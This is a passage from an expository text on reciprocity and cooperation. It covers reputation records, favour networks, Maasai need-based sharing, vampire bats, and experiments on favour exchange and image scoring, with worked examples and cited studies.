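Suppose Ann can delete any entry and has δ = 0.9. Whatever she does today, she can show the same record tomorrow, so her prospects never get worse. Helping lowers her payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only if a good entry raises her expected future payoff by at least 1. But that future payoff can never exceed 30, even if everyone helps her in every round and she never helps again. She will therefore help at most about 30 times, which is 1 per cent of her opportunities if she stays for 3,000 rounds.

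If she can add entries instead, she can immediately give herself any record she might earn later, so her prospects never improve. She then helps only to keep them from falling. If records contain mistakes, her prospects will sometimes fall even when she helps. Because they can fall only so far, the number of times she helps is again limited.

People who stay for a moderate time can sustain some cooperation, but which games favour it depends on how they can edit their records. If they can add entries, strategic complements help, as they do when records are honest. If they can delete entries, strategic substitutes help, and complements rule out cooperation in equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, had already found that strict equilibria cannot support cooperation if people can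 erase their records.

### Friends in common

In a village, people mostly deal with a few friends and neighbours, who hear about each other's refusals without a formal record. In 2012 the economists Matthew Jackson, Tomas Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu Tan studied which networks of friends can support favours when two people need each other too rarely to keep exchanging favours on their own.

Suppose that Ann and Ben each need a favour from the other once in 20 months on average, and that δ is 0.9 per month. The future of their relationship is then worth 0.9 to each of them, but a favour costs 1, so they would refuse each other. Now add Carla, who has the same relationship with both. Ann's two ties are together worth 1.8. If she refuses Ben, that tie ends, and she has only her tie with Carla, worth 0.9. Carla can see that Ann would now refuse her too, so it is in Carla's own interest to stop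 helping Ann. Refusing Ben would therefore save Ann 1 and lose her 1.8, so she helps him.

The same calculation would work for 50 people in a ring, each with two friends. But a single refusal would leave the two people involved with one tie each. Those ties would then fail, and the failures would spread until the whole ring had collapsed. In a network of triangles, the losses stay local. If Carla also belongs to a triangle with Dan and Emma, that triangle survives because each member still has two ties inside it.

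Jackson and colleagues therefore looked for networks in which a refusal harms only people close to the refuser. They found that any two people who exchange favours in such a network must have a friend in common, and they call such a tie "supported". If everyone is in the same position, the network is a "social quilt" of small groups in which everyone knows everyone, joined without larger loops. The rarer the favours, the larger the groups must be. If friends need each other only once in five years, a tie is worth 0.3, so each person needs four ties and the groups have five members.

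The researchers examined favour networks in 75 villages in rural India and found high levels of support, meaning that people who exchange favours often have a friend in common. Their argument predicts this, but friends of friends also meet more easily, so people would often have friends in common even if this did nothing to enforce favours. Even where many ties are supported, favours may not balance, because whole communities or isolated members may still have too few chances to repay.

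### Exclusion and forgiveness

If Ben refuses Ann, the whole triangle collapses, including the tie between Ann and Carla, although neither of them did anything wrong. They would be better off if they could exclude Ben and go on helping each other. The economists Nageeb Ali and David Miller showed in 2016 why this is difficult if people learn about refusals only from each other.

Suppose Carla was away when Ben refused Ann, and exclusion is permanent. If Ann tells Carla, they will both drop Ben, and Ann will have only Carla left. That tie is worth 0.9, so the next time Carla asks for a favour, Ann does better if she keeps quiet about Ben and refuses. Ali and Miller found that, for this reason, permanent exclusion cannot support more cooperation in any relationship than the two partners could sustain by themselves.

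Ann has more to lose by refusing to help Carla if Ben can be forgiven. Suppose that Ann and Carla take Ben back after a year, but that giving among the three ends for good if anyone else refuses before then. Ben's return is worth 0.25 to Ann today, which brings the value of her prospects to 1.15, so she keeps helping Carla. Ben would lose 1.29 from a year without his two friends, which is still enough to deter him from refusing. In this example, the exclusion must last at least 8 months to deter Ben, and at most 20 months for Ann to keep helping Carla until he returns.

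### Choosing partners

People can also use reputations to decide whom to deal with, which Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) call reputation-based partner choice. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, they argue that this may be the main reason a good reputation is valuable. Suppose Ann reads everybody's drafts. When Carla looks for a co-author, she picks Ann, who has shown that she is able and willing to help, and both benefit from working together.

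In partner choice, Carla picks the partner who is best for her, so she has no temptation to ignore Ann's reputation. Unlike in indirect reciprocity, she gives up nothing to reward Ann. Partner choice can also explain gifts to charity, which people make without knowing whether the recipients ever helped anyone. It predicts that help will escalate, because donors compete to look better than others. Roberts and colleagues cite an analysis of online fundraising in which men responded to other men's large donations to attractive women by making large donations themselves.

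In experiments, people give more when others can see them, and more still when they know that others will choose partners afterwards. But Roberts and colleagues report that whether people choose the most generous as allies seems to depend on context. Some donors hide their good deeds, perhaps because conspicuous generosity can look calculating.

Roberts and colleagues doubt that indirect reciprocity can sustain help in large, fluid societies, because people who meet only once are unlikely to know each other's reputations. Websites can supply that knowledge. van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, created new profiles on a site where members provide each other with free services, and used them to send many requests. Members were more likely to agree if the profile showed a history of serving others. This supports indirect reciprocity, though some members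 may have agreed in the hope that the same person would help them later.

Simple reputations also work better when people can choose whom to help. Under image scoring, Carla can then pass Ben over, help Dan instead and keep her good name. Clark and colleagues find a similar benefit when people can walk away from a meeting, so that neither person helps or exploits the other. People aren't tempted to walk away from someone who would have helped, because mutual help is worth more. The group can therefore leave walking away off the record and mark only those who stay and refuse. Records of a person's own acts then support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma.

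### The price of a new name

Exclusion and records deter people only if they cannot return under a new name, which many websites let them do for free. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the consequences in 2001. In their model, people cannot edit individual entries in their record, but they can discard the whole record by taking a new name.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and a group treats newcomers as well as established members. Ben can then refuse his partner, change his name and do the same at the next meeting, earning 3 each time instead of 2. To deter him, starting again has to lower his payoff at the next meeting by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Since nobody can tell Ben from a real newcomer, everyone who joins has to take the same loss.

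Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. If a newcomer helps at her first meeting and gets nothing back, she earns −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. A smaller loss would be enough to deter Ben, so members could help newcomers 63 per cent of the time and still deter him. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes and can change their names, no equilibrium supports much more cooperation than this convention.

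Groups can avoid distrusting newcomers by charging an entry fee, but this keeps out people who would gain less from membership than the fee. Groups can also give each person one free name that cannot be replaced. Friedman and Resnick designed an encrypted version of this scheme to preserve privacy.

### Why relationships start small

The same problem arises when two people can stay together as long as they like, but either can leave and start again with a stranger who knows nothing about them. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, call a pattern of behaviour sustainable if nobody gains by cheating and then starting the pattern again with someone new. If every relationship began with full help, losing one would not matter, because the next would be just as good.

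With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the beginning of a relationship must again be worth 1.11 less than its continuation. The pair can do this by exchanging favours of a little under half the usual size at their first meeting and full favours after that. Less patient people need a slower start, and at δ = 0.5 they must do nothing for each other at the first meeting.

An expensive gift, such as an engagement ring or a lavish business dinner, can serve the same purpose. It has to be worth less to the recipient than it costs the giver, because otherwise a cheat who kept starting new relationships would get back in gifts as much as he gave.

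Any particular couple would gain by skipping the slow start, as long as everyone else kept to it. If all couples did so, nothing would deter cheating. Ghosh and Ray solve this by assuming that some people are short-sighted and will always cheat. A new couple then has its own reason to begin with a small favour, which exposes a cheat while little is at stake. If enough of the people looking for partners are like this, each couple's own caution supports the best pattern that the whole group could sustain.

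Ghosh and Ray find signs of this caution in markets where courts play little part. Lenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan gave new clients a small "testing loan". In Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar, borrowers and buyers on credit got better terms the longer a relationship lasted. When political violence disrupted the supply of Kenyan roses, exporters cut deliveries to all their clients, but less to those they had known longest.

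## Giving without keeping accounts

People in the models decide whom to help using running balances, tokens or reputations, all of which preserve some information about the past. Yet most people would be offended if a close friend kept a tally of favours, and anthropologists have described communities where people share for generations without one. These people may be keeping count privately, or giving may be able to last without a count as long as people have some other way to tell who would refuse to help them.

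### Gifts and settled debts

In *The Gift* (1925), the French sociologist Marcel Mauss compared gift-giving in Polynesia, Melanesia and the American Northwest. He argued that the gifts looked voluntary, but people had to give, accept and reciprocate. At the potlatch, a feast on the Northwest coast where chiefs gave away or destroyed large quantities of goods, a chief who could not return more than he had received lost rank, so the givers Mauss described were keeping accounts.

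The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins distinguished three kinds of reciprocity in a 1965 essay. In generalized reciprocity, people give without keeping accounts and go on giving even if nothing comes back. Any duty to make a return has no set date or amount. In balanced reciprocity, people expect something of equal worth within a limited time, and stop giving if it does not arrive. Sahlins thought that people give most freely within the household, exchange more evenly with distant members of the tribe, and try to get something for nothing from outsiders, which he called negative reciprocity. Biologists use "generalized reciprocity" to mean something else, the habit of passing help on to a new person.

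The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Debt* (2011) that paying a debt in full can end a relationship. He cites Laura Bohannan, who lived among the Tiv of rural Nigeria, where neighbours constantly brought each other small gifts of food. A woman who received some eggs had to bring back something worth a bit more or a bit less. Returning their exact value suggested that she wanted nothing more to do with the giver. Graeber also tells of the naturalist Ernest Thompson Seton, whose father gave him a bill for everything his childhood had cost. Paying it would leave father and son free to walk away from each other.

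In Graeber's view, close friends and relatives give what they can to whoever needs it. They are equal in that each knows the other would do the same, even if the occasion never arises. They act as if the relationship will last for ever, so there is no date for settling up.

Möbius's model of favours between two people partly supports this. In the model, repaying a favour takes less patience than doing one when neither owes the other, so exact repayment returns the pair to the point where giving is hardest to restart. The relationship still continues if both are patient enough, because each expects to gain from further exchange.

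### Ask if in need, give if able

*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) describes how Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania have one set of rules for debts and another for help in need. Under *esile*, which means debt, a herder who receives an animal must later return one at least as valuable. The word for the repayment means to set free or untie a knot. Heirs inherit unpaid debts. A creditor can forgive a debt, but may then call the debtor "Pasile" (one whose debt I have forgiven), a mild public reproach.

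The other arrangement is *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord". Osotua partners ask each other for livestock only when in need, and only for as much as they need. The partner gives if he can without endangering his own herd. The gift creates no debt, even speaking of payment is improper, and the animals given each way need not balance over time.

Aktipis and colleagues compared the two systems in a simulation of two households that each begin with 70 animals and need at least 64 to live. Herds grow by about 3.4 per cent a year, but in any year a household has a one in ten chance of losing about 30 per cent of its animals. A household that stays below 64 for two years in a row drops out of the simulation. Under the debt rule, a herder lends only to a partner who has repaid any earlier loan, and borrowers repay as soon as they can without falling below 64.

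Pairs that shared according to need kept their herds longer than pairs that kept accounts, and both did better than pairs that shared nothing. Without sharing, only about a quarter of households are still herding after 50 years, according to a later version of the simulation by Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023), in *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*. Need-based sharing also tied the partners' fates together more closely and left wealth more equal:

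| Rule | Correlation between the partners' survival times | Inequality of herds (Gini coefficient, 0 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | about 0 | 0.576 |
| Debts | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| Need | 0.54 | 0.418 |

To see why debts do worse, suppose that Ann and Ben each have 80 animals and Ben loses 24. He now has 56, eight fewer than the 64 he needs. Ordinary growth would take four years to make up the difference, and he can't wait that long. Ann gives him eight and still has 72.

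If the eight animals are a loan, Ben's herd of 64 grows by about two a year and he hands over the increase, so he needs four years to repay. His herd stays at the minimum all that time, with a 34 per cent chance of another loss, and Ann will not lend again while he owes her anything. If the animals are a gift, Ben has 73 after four normal years and Ann has 82. A second loss of 30 per cent would then leave him 13 short, and she could still make up the difference. Both herds grow at the same rate, so the two households own the same total under either rule, and repayment only moves animals away from the household nearer to ruin.

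Need-based sharing works like insurance. When Ben suffers a loss, nine times out of ten Ann has not, so she usually has animals to spare that are worth more to him than to her. In simulations, its advantage was clearest when a disaster took 20 to 30 per cent of a herd, or struck in 5 to 10 per cent of years. If disasters are very mild, nobody needs help, and if they are very severe, nobody survives.

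Insurance is good for the pair, but Ann must also have a reason to rescue Ben. Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, that each of them needs a rescue in one year out of ten, and that δ is 0.95 per year. The future of the relationship is worth 0.95 × 0.2/0.05 = 3.8 to Ann, so she will give up 1 to keep it, even if she has already rescued Ben five times and he has never had to rescue her.

This works because each partner can see whether the other has animals to spare, and so would recognise a refusal. If they could not see this and followed Möbius's rule, they would be just patient enough to let one of them get a single rescue ahead, and would leave a third of all needs unmet.

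The simulations do not test whether herders would be tempted to refuse, because Aktipis and colleagues gave each herder a fixed rule and a fixed chance of following it. They found that neither kind of sharing reliably beat not sharing unless partners gave at least 80 per cent of the time when asked and able. Need-based sharing does best if both partners practise it, so each has to know that the other does. They can know this from a shared word with well-known rules, such as osotua.

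### False claims and shared disasters

While a borrower can cheat by not repaying, people cheat under need-based sharing by asking when they are not in need or refusing when they are able to give. Both are difficult with cattle, because neighbours can see them. A herder could look poor by lodging some of his animals in another man's herd, a recognised practice among the Maasai. But Aktipis and colleagues compared the animals that herders kept with the animals they owned and found correlations of 0.98 among 183 Mukogodo Maasai in Kenya and 0.97 among 44 Karimojong in Uganda, so few people could be hiding much.

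Some animals have a signal of need that is even harder to fake. Norway rats give more food to a hungry partner, and they apparently recognise hunger by smell. According to *The smell of hunger*, the odour probably comes from recently eaten food, digestion or a pheromone, none of which a well-fed rat could easily imitate.

Insurance also tempts people to be careless, since someone else will bear part of the loss. Osotua partners expect each other to manage their herds responsibly and with restraint. They also choose each other carefully, because people say the relationship cannot be broken once formed.

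In simulations by Lightner and colleagues, herders who regularly asked for animals they did not need survived about as well as honest ones, provided that everyone still asked when truly short. A false claim moves animals from one herd to another without destroying any, and the giver never falls below the minimum. Refusals always reduced survival, and they did more damage in larger groups. Both partners in a simulated pair had the same habits, so the result shows that a little greed does not ruin a partnership, but it does not show whether an honest herder would lose out to a greedy partner.

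Lightner and colleagues also asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania to imagine that they had 20 cows and that someone with whom they had osotua asked for help. Respondents offered an average of 2.8 cows if the person had lost cattle to a drought and 2.4 if he wanted cattle to pay for a second marriage. Only one respondent refused outright. Because the cows were hypothetical, the answers show what people think is proper more than what they would do. Many of those interviewed said they had osotua with "everyone", and those who named more close partners had less trouble feeding their households. Insurance would produce this pattern, but well-fed households may also find it easier to make friends.

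Need-based sharing fails when disaster strikes everyone at once. Herders try to guard against this by choosing partners who live in different terrain, where the risks differ. The highlands, for example, are wetter but have more disease. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, drought and epidemics hit most of Maasai country for nineteen years. Hardly anyone had animals to spare, and civil war broke out. The Maasai call this period Emutai, the wiping out.

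It would also be hard to sustain where wealth is easy to hide, as in a bank account, or where the same partner is always in need. Ann's 3.8 depends on Ben being as likely to rescue her as she is to rescue him. If she never needed him, she would gain nothing from the arrangement, and only affection or duty would keep her giving.

Accounts work better for needs that people can foresee. If Ann always needs help on Tuesdays and Ben on Fridays, they can take turns, and a missed turn is easy to recognise. Ranchers in the American Southwest use both systems. They trade labour for branding and rounding up cattle, and most expect labour in return. When a neighbour is injured or dies, they help without expecting anything back except similar help if they face similar trouble.

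### Do people and animals keep track?

Researchers usually look for reciprocity by asking whether individuals give more to those who give more to them. In *Natural Cooperators* (2013), Jaeggi and Gurven call this correlation contingency and treat it as a necessary condition for reciprocity. In a meta-analysis from the same year, they combined evidence on food sharing from 32 populations of humans and other primates. The correlation between giving and receiving was 0.20 on their most conservative measure and 0.48 on their least conservative. It was similar in humans and other primates, and about as strong as the effects of kinship and of tolerated scrounging, in which an owner gives up food because defending it is not worth the trouble.

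These correlations are real but moderate. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in giving, and one of 0.48 for 23 per cent. Even a much stronger correlation would not show that people keep count of favours. If Ann and Ben like each other or live side by side, each will give more to the other than to Carla, even if neither remembers any past favours.

In three of the six hunter-gatherer camps studied in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, people shared food mostly with those who shared with them, while in the other three this pattern was weak. The reciprocal camps had more stable membership, as one would expect if giving depends on the chance of meeting again. But they were also about twice as large, and six camps are too few to tell whether stability or size explains the difference. Among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines,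 people who divided resources in an experimental game often favoured those in need, and gave more to less cooperative camp-mates than to cooperative ones. Lightner and colleagues cite similar reports that the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa kept little or no score of who shared meat and seldom punished able-bodied people who ate more than their share.

Vampire bats are the best-known animal example. They feed only on blood and can starve after two or three nights without a meal, so bats that have fed will often regurgitate blood for those that have not. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson estimated that a typical gift brings the donor about 6 hours closer to starvation and gives the hungry bat about 18 more hours, the same ratio as b = 3 and c = 1.

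The review *Reciprocity* describes how researchers test this in captivity. They remove one bat, keep it from feeding for a day, return it to the group and record who feeds it. Gerald Carter and Wilkinson did this with 20 bats over two years. In their 2013 results, how much food a bat had received from another best predicted how much it gave that bat, and was 8.5 times as important as kinship. Nearly two thirds of the pairs that shared food were unrelated. Donors started feedings more often than hungry bats did, so begging and harassment cannot be the main explanation.

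Bats respond to need as well as to past help, since those in the direst need are the most likely to get food, according to *Principles of cooperation across systems*. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) explains that partnerships develop among bats that also roost together and groom each other. A bat could therefore feed its usual companions without keeping a tally, and the amounts given and received would still match over two years. Testing whether bats keep a tally would require preventing a bat from repaying and seeing whether its partner stopped feeding it.

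The evidence on great apes has a similar gap. They return grooming, support in fights and other help over long periods, but researchers dispute whether they repay food soon after receiving it, according to *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*. One would expect animals that help their friends to show long-run balance without prompt repayment.

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give in order to get something comparable back, from communal relationships, in which they give because the other person needs it. In their 1979 experiment, men helped a woman with a task, and she either repaid them at once or only thanked them. If she was married, the men liked her more when she repaid them. If she was single and new to the area, so that a closer relationship seemed possible, they liked her less when she repaid them.

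Clark (1984) then had pairs of students search a grid of numbers for particular sequences and share a joint reward. The second student could use a pen of the same colour as the first student's, which hid who had found what, or one of a different colour. Strangers mostly chose a different colour, and friends did so much less often. In a 1989 experiment by Clark, Mills and D. M. Corcoran, students could check a set of lights while their partner worked in another room. Friends looked more often than strangers when the lights showed that the partner needed help, but strangers looked more often when the lights showed that the partner had made a large contribution.

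So friends do keep track of each other's needs, rather than of who has done more. A sceptic could object that the participants were students doing small tasks on a single afternoon. A friend who does not care who circled more numbers may still notice, after a year, that he has always done the driving.

### Noticing a large imbalance

Some people do notice imbalances, as Ellickson's neighbours did when they took steps to get even. It is harder to tell whether such loose attention could be what keeps people giving. In Möbius's model, it amounts to a running balance with a high limit, which requires patience. In the worked example, a pair can keep to a limit of ten favours only if δ is at least about 0.998 per period.

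If a period is a week, that δ is about 0.9 a year, which doesn't require unusual patience. Two friends who can each do the other a favour about once a month could therefore ignore small differences, react only when one of them is ten favours ahead, and lose about 5 per cent of favours. Here the sceptic has a point, because people who say they never count may be relying on a very generous limit. But if a period is a month, the same limit requires a δ of about 0.98 a year, and few people are that patient.

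Loose counting cannot explain osotua. When each partner needs a rescue about once in ten years, it typically takes more than forty years for one of them to have received three more rescues than the other. For most of his adult life, a herder would have no imbalance that large to notice, but he would know at once if a partner with plenty of cattle refused to help him.

People who keep count of favours will eventually stop helping a friend who has been ill for years and has given nothing back, while people who look only at refusals will carry on. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that herders may be allowed to drop a greedy, stingy or irresponsible osotua partner but not an unfortunate one, and they leave this for future fieldwork. If they are right, this kind of giving lasts without anyone keeping count, but it still depends on people recognising unwillingness to give.

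### Passing help on

People sometimes give without any attention to the recipient's past. Someone holds a door for Ann, and she holds the next one for Ben.

Boyd and Richerson's 1989 model, in which help travels round a circle, shows how quickly the reason to pass help on weakens. Suppose that each of n people helps the next one as long as they themselves received help in the previous round. If Ann refuses once, the refusal passes from person to person and gets back to her n − 1 rounds later. If w is the chance of each further round, helping pays only if

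w^(n−1) × b > c.

With two people, this is the condition for tit-for-tat. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the circle can have at most 11 members. If w falls to 0.5, it can have only two.

Most communities have no fixed circle, which makes matters worse. Suppose that in a group of 50, everyone who receives help passes it on to a random member, except for two people who never help anyone. Ann helps Ben, and the chain continues until it reaches either Ann or one of the two refusers. It is equally likely to reach any of the three first, so the help returns to Ann about a third of the time. Returned help is worth 3 to her, so she gets back about 1 on average, which is what she gave up. Since Ben may be one of the refusers, she loses slightly on average even if she doesn't mind waiting. Two refusers would have the same effect in a group of 5,000, where she would also wait much longer.

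People who refuse to help receive as much of the passed-on help as anybody else, because nobody considers how they behaved. In 2007 Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch showed that, for this reason, passing help on cannot evolve by itself. It can evolve, and increase the total amount of help, if people also repay some favours directly or deal only with their neighbours.

Help is more likely to come straight back when people have few neighbours. In a row of houses where everybody deals only with the people on either side, Ben can pass Ann's help on to only two people, and one of them is Ann. Half of the time it comes straight back to her, which is worth 1.5 to her on average, and a refuser ten doors away doesn't change that. If Ben has four neighbours, the immediate return is worth only 0.75, and the rest has to reach her through longer chains of people.

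In other models, passing help on is also favoured by, for example, very small groups or the freedom to leave a group after a refusal. All these conditions make it more likely that help reaches people who will pass it on. In the simulations of *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity*, people who pass help on do well if they are mostly linked to others who do the same, and a few links to other kinds of people let the habit spread further.

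Chains of help also need people to start them, because each chain eventually ends. If everyone who receives help passes it on nine times out of ten, an unprompted favour leads to an average of ten acts of help, including the first.

Animals and people sometimes pass help on. Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky trained Norway rats to pull a stick that delivered food to a neighbouring rat, and found in 2007 that rats pulled more often for an unfamiliar neighbour if other rats had recently fed them. People may need a larger favour to prompt them. In the field study *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks*, passers-by thanked someone more often for holding a door with visible effort, but they were no more likely to agree when a different person then asked them to fill in a survey.

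## What experiments with people show

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people return favours because they remember them or because they like each other. In an experiment, researchers can bring strangers together, pay them according to what they do, and control what each learns about the others' past.

### Keeping a running balance

According to Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, only one earlier experiment had directly tested a model of favour exchange. In that experiment, Roy used Möbius's version of the model in 2012 and found that people do more favours when favours are worth more to the receiver.

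Degan and colleagues had 194 people, mostly undergraduates, play in pairs at a Canadian laboratory. In each round, both players decided whether to do the other a favour worth 10. A favour cost the giver either 1 or a higher amount, which was 11 in half of the sessions and 15 in the rest, so a favour was worth doing only at the low cost. Only the giver knew whether the cost was low or high. Each player had the low cost in 45 per cent of rounds, and the two players never had the low cost in the same round. After every round, the pair continued with a probability of 0.85, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.85. When a match ended, the players moved on to new partners.

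Players did 54 per cent of the cheap favours and 11 per cent of the expensive ones. Degan and colleagues score each pair from 0, for doing every expensive favour and no cheap one, to 100, for doing every cheap favour and no expensive one. The average score was 63, but a pair that did no favours would score about 12 when an expensive favour cost 11, and about 40 when it cost 15. The players' rates of giving imply that they achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain over doing no favours when an expensive favour cost 11, and 44 per cent when it cost 15.

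They would have earned more under Möbius's rule. A pair that lets one person get one favour ahead can expect 71 per cent of the possible gain, and a pair that allows a lead of two can expect 86 per cent. Both versions are equilibria at these payoffs.

To find out what players were doing instead, Degan and colleagues estimated which mix of strategies best fits the last five matches of each session:

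| Treatment | Never help | Help whenever it is cheap | Running balance, limit 1 or 2 | Strict turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost 15 | 46% | 27% | 12% | 15% |
| High cost 11 | 52% | 15% | 29% | 5% |
| High cost 15, balance on screen | 44% | 24% | 25% | 8% |
| High cost 11, balance on screen | 19% | 42% | 39% | 0% |

Many people helped whenever the burden was small, although this is not an equilibrium, because a player can pretend that every favour is a large burden. The estimates for strict turn-taking are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

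Keeping a running balance may be more common than the table suggests. Someone who keeps count but never reaches the limit behaves exactly like someone who helps whenever it is cheap, and matches averaged only about seven rounds. Players who were ahead were also roughly 5 to 15 percentage points less likely to do a cheap favour, depending on the treatment.

Players could always work out the balance from the list of past rounds, but in half of the sessions a large coloured box also showed it. The share of behaviour that fits a running balance was 11 to 12 percentage points higher in those sessions. Showing the balance did not significantly change the number of favours, and it significantly raised the pairs' scores only when the high cost was 11.

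Hardly anyone used a more profitable way of settling up, in which a player who has reached the limit repays even when the cost is high. If Ben owes Ann a favour and spends 11 to give her 10, the pair loses 1, but Ann can start helping him again at once. With a high cost of 11, this version of the rule is also an equilibrium, and it would bring a pair 96 to 98 per cent of the possible gain. Players preferred to let the player who had given more stop giving until the other could repay at a low cost. Degan and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to give a generous partner a rest than to require a very costly repayment.

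### Rewarding a good record

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested whether people reward strangers who have helped others. In their experiment, 79 Swiss students in eight groups played under pseudonyms, and each had six chances to give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. The giver could see all of the receiver's earlier decisions and knew the receiver would have no chance to repay. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reports that in seven of the eight groups, the students who got money had better records on average than those who got nothing.

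*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) lists nine later experiments of this type, all with the same main result, and adds another, with 60 people in London. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could each give up 50 pence so that someone else received £2. If a person's score is their gifts minus their refusals, receivers who got money scored about 0.9 above their group's average, and those who got nothing scored about 0.5 below it. Eleven of the 60 always gave or always refused, whatever the receiver's score, and in a second analysis the effect was significant only when they were excluded.

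In the London experiment, those who gave the most tended to earn the least. This was partly bad luck, because the computer assigned roles at random and people who were often givers had fewer chances to receive. The researchers also suspect that 12 rounds were too few for a good record to bring much in return.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied how much people knew about a receiver when deciding whether to give. They had 192 students at Penn State University play 14 rounds, in which no two people met twice. Giving brought the receiver $1.25 and cost the giver 25 cents in half of the sessions and 75 cents in the others. Some students knew nothing about the receiver, and some knew whether the receiver had given at the last opportunity. Others also knew whether the person the receiver had helped or refused on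 that occasion had given.

When giving cost 75 cents, people gave 19 per cent of the time if they had no information, and more with each extra piece of information. When it cost 25 cents, they gave 75 per cent of the time without information. Knowing the receiver's last decision did not raise this rate, but knowing the context as well seemed to.

Under Nowak and Sigmund's condition, that the chance of knowing someone's reputation must exceed c/b, nobody should give without information. Some people still gave, so they had other reasons. One may have been the habit of passing help on. In the high-cost sessions without information, people gave 39 per cent of the time if someone had given to them the last time they were the receiver, and 12 per cent if not.

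### Giving with and without an audience

When Ann helps someone with a good record, she may want to reward that person or to improve her own record. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated these motives by hiding some people's records. They had 80 students in Zurich play 80 rounds in groups of 16. In each round, half of them could give up 6 points so that someone else received 15. Others could see each person's last five decisions as giver for only half of the experiment, either the first 40 rounds or the last 40, and everybody knew this in advance.

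| | Receiver's record visible | Receiver's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Giver's record visible | 74% gave | 69% gave |
| Giver's record hidden | 37% gave | 32% gave |

People gave about twice as often when giving could improve their reputation. In all five groups, people whose own records were hidden still gave more to receivers with better records. They had nothing to gain from this, so some people reward good conduct for its own sake. Others gave even when neither record was visible, so they could not have been rewarding the receiver's reputation or protecting their own.

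Someone who had helped four times out of five earned an average of 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.9 for someone who had helped all five times and nothing for someone who had never helped. Four out of five was the most common visible record. Occasional refusals also increase a player's payoff in models where observers forgive them.

Twenty of the 80 people never helped while their own records were hidden, but helped several times when others could see them. Twelve of them also ignored the receiver's record. People who gave at least twice as often when their records were visible, and who ignored the receiver's record, earned 23 per cent more than their group's average. People who rewarded good records, and whose giving depended less on being seen, earned 31 per cent less than average. If others copied whoever earned most, as in the evolutionary models, the people who reward good conduct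 would soon disappear. This fits Leimar and Hammerstein's objection to image scoring, since the records did not show whom a person had refused.

A reputation from one setting can also affect behaviour in another. In a 2002 experiment that Milinski describes, groups of six alternated between the donation game and a game in which each player could pay into a common fund. The experimenters increased the fund and divided it equally, so each player earned most by paying nothing. Players who had not paid got less help in the next donation game, and payments stayed high. After round 16, some groups learned they would play only the fund game from then on, and their payments collapsed. In a later experiment, players had two pseudonyms and paid much more under the one they also used in the donation game.

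The best-known test outside the laboratory is a field experiment with 2,413 people in California, which Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak reported in 2013. To prevent blackouts, an electricity company wanted households to join a programme that let it turn down their air conditioners when demand was close to exceeding supply. The researchers put sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings. Residents signed some sheets with their name and flat number, and others with an anonymous code. Three times as many people signed up when their neighbours could identify them. The effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment, which the company had offered before.

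This is strong evidence that people help more when others will know about it, but weaker evidence of indirect reciprocity, because nobody measured whether neighbours later did more favours for those who had signed up. People might also sign up in the hope that others will choose them as friends. Roberts and colleagues cite a later review that found less evidence of indirect reciprocity, both in the laboratory and outside it, than researchers usually assume.

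### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

Experimental results differ most on whether people excuse someone for refusing to help a selfish person, as they would if they judged by standing but not if they judged by image scoring.

Milinski and three colleagues tested image scoring and standing in 2001 by placing a secret accomplice, who refused everybody, in each of 23 groups. The other six members of each group played for 16 rounds and had good reason to refuse the accomplice. Players who did so were then refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They seem to have expected this, because they compensated by refusing others less often. Half the groups received extra information about the context of each decision, but it had no clear effect, perhaps because everyone had watched every meeting anyway.

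Milinski thinks people prefer scoring because it still works when they have missed some decisions. Someone with a score of +15 is clearly generous even if observers have missed a few. But one missing decision can leave observers unable to judge whether a refusal was justified.

Milinski counts the results of Bolton and colleagues as similar to his own, while *Cooperation through Image Scoring* lists them as evidence for standing. The rates at which people gave, when they knew the context, show how both readings are possible:

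| What the receiver did last time | Giving costs 25 cents | Giving costs 75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to someone who had given | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had given | 50% | 29% |

People treated a justified refusal more kindly than an unjustified one, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. They also seem to have thought less of those who gave to a refuser, as they would under stern judging, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger.

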